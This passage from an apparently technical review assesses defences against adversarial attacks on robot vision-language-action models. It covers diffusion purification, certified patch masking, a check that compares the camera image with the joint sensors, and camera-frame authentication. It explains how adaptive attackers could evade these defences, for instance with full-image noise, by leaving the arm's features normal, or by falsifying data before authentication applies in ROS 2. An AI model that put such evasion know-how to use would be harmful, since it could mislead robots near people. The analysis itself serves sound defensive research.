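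Learned purifiers rebuild the image with a trained network. A diffusion purifier adds random noise to hide the attacker's pattern, then removes the noise and the pattern together. Too little added noise leaves the attack in place, and too much may erase details such as the tip of a needle. *CoDefend* (2025) trains only the purifier and leaves the vision-language model unchanged, so a robot's owner could in principle put a similar purifier in front of an existing VLA. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes methods that need no training, including one that adds a second perturbation to counteract the attacker's.

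Purifiers need to be tested against attackers who can compute gradients through them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) includes such tests, but on software agents that read web pages rather than on robots. In one grey-box test on shopping pages, a purifier kept the agent's accuracy at 85% (uncertainty range about 77% to 93%). Those perturbations were visible, and a web agent can usually wait longer for a clean image than a moving robot arm can. Sun and colleagues also argue that image-rebuilding defences look strong partly because faint noise leaves an image's meaning intact.

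### Why patch defences may not carry over

*CertVLA* offers a guarantee against patches by covering parts of the image. The defender prepares a set of masks, at least one of which will completely hide any patch up to a certain size, wherever it lies. The method then works as follows:

1. Cover the image with one mask and compute an action.
2. Add each mask in the set as a second cover and compute the action again.
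3. Accept the action from step 1 if none of the second masks changes it by more than they normally do on clean images.
4. Otherwise, start again with a different first mask.

One of the second masks must have hidden the whole patch, so an accepted action is close to one the policy would choose without seeing the patch. This holds for any patch pattern, however well the attacker knows the defence. It does not guarantee that the robot will complete the task, because a policy can still make a mistake when part of its view is covered.

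In simulation, OpenVLA-OFT completed 94% of tasks under patch attacks with this defence, and every decision in those runs passed the check. π0 completed 83.5%, but passed every check in only 61.75% of all runs. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch, four with a patch, and six with a patch and the defence. That two-trial difference could easily be chance. The method is also slow, because with 64 masks, one of the settings tested, a single decision takes at least 66 policy runs and can take 4,161.

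The guarantee covers only changes within one connected region that fits inside a square of limited size, 38 pixels wide in some of the tests. It doesn't cover full-image noise, because every masked copy would still contain some of the noise, and all the copies might lead to the same wrong action. The check could then accept that action and issue a false certificate. A universal perturbation that always pushes the arm in one direction seems especially likely to cause this, though the study did not test one.

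### Comparing the camera with the joint sensors

Wang and colleagues proposed a check in 2026 that doesn't depend on where the attack lies in the image. Sensors measure the angles of the robot's joints. Software combines these angles with the arm's shape and the camera's position to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. It then finds where the VLA's image features look most like a robot. If the two places are too far apart, it raises an alarm.

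Against seven patch attacks on OpenVLA, the check scored at least 0.99, compared with about 0.92 for feature squeezing on the same scale. It also detected a false second robot arm (0.97), which feature squeezing could barely distinguish from a clean image (0.53). When the check raises an alarm, the software makes the model ignore the suspicious parts of the image. On a real arm, a patch cut success from 19 of 20 trials to 5, and the defence raised it to 16.

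The team also tested attackers who knew about the check and optimised their patches both to disrupt the action and to keep the detection score low. As the attackers gave more weight to avoiding detection, the patches became less harmful, until they did about as much harm as random noise.

The check could probably catch some full-image attacks. For example, Zhang and colleagues' noise distorts OpenVLA's image features, which could then indicate the wrong position for the robot even though a person would still see the arm where it really is. One of the patches that the check detected also disturbed features across much of the image.

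A full-image attacker who knew about the check would be harder to catch. They can adjust every pixel, so they might keep the arm's features normal while changing those of the cup the arm is reaching for. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their defence can miss attacks on how the model perceives objects. Their tests with informed attackers used only patches, which alter far fewer pixels.

Even a successful alarm would be less useful against full-image noise than against a patch. The software can ignore a patch and continue, but noise across the whole image would force it to stop the robot or hand control to a person, which might be what an attacker wants. False alarms also matter more on a robot than in a test of separate images. At 20 checks per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% would interrupt the robot about every five seconds, unless the software waited for several alarms in a row.

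### Authenticating the camera's images

Authenticating camera frames can stop full-image noise without making the policy more robust. The camera, or the computer attached to it, uses a secret key to compute a short code from each frame. The receiving program checks the code and rejects the frame if even one pixel has changed by one grey level, so making the noise faint doesn't help the attacker. The code should also cover a frame number or the time, so an attacker can't replay an old frame with its valid code.

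This protects images only between the point where the code is added and the point where a program checks it. Shen and colleagues got past the protections in ROS 2 by falsifying data before those protections applied, so the receiving program accepted the false images as genuine. A camera that signs frames in its own hardware would remove much of this weakness. The receiving program also has to check the code before it resizes the frame, because resizing changes almost every pixel. An attacker on the computer that runs the policy can still add noise after the check.

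Image authentication can't detect a printed patch, a coloured spotlight or a film on the lens, because these alter the light before the camera records and signs the image.
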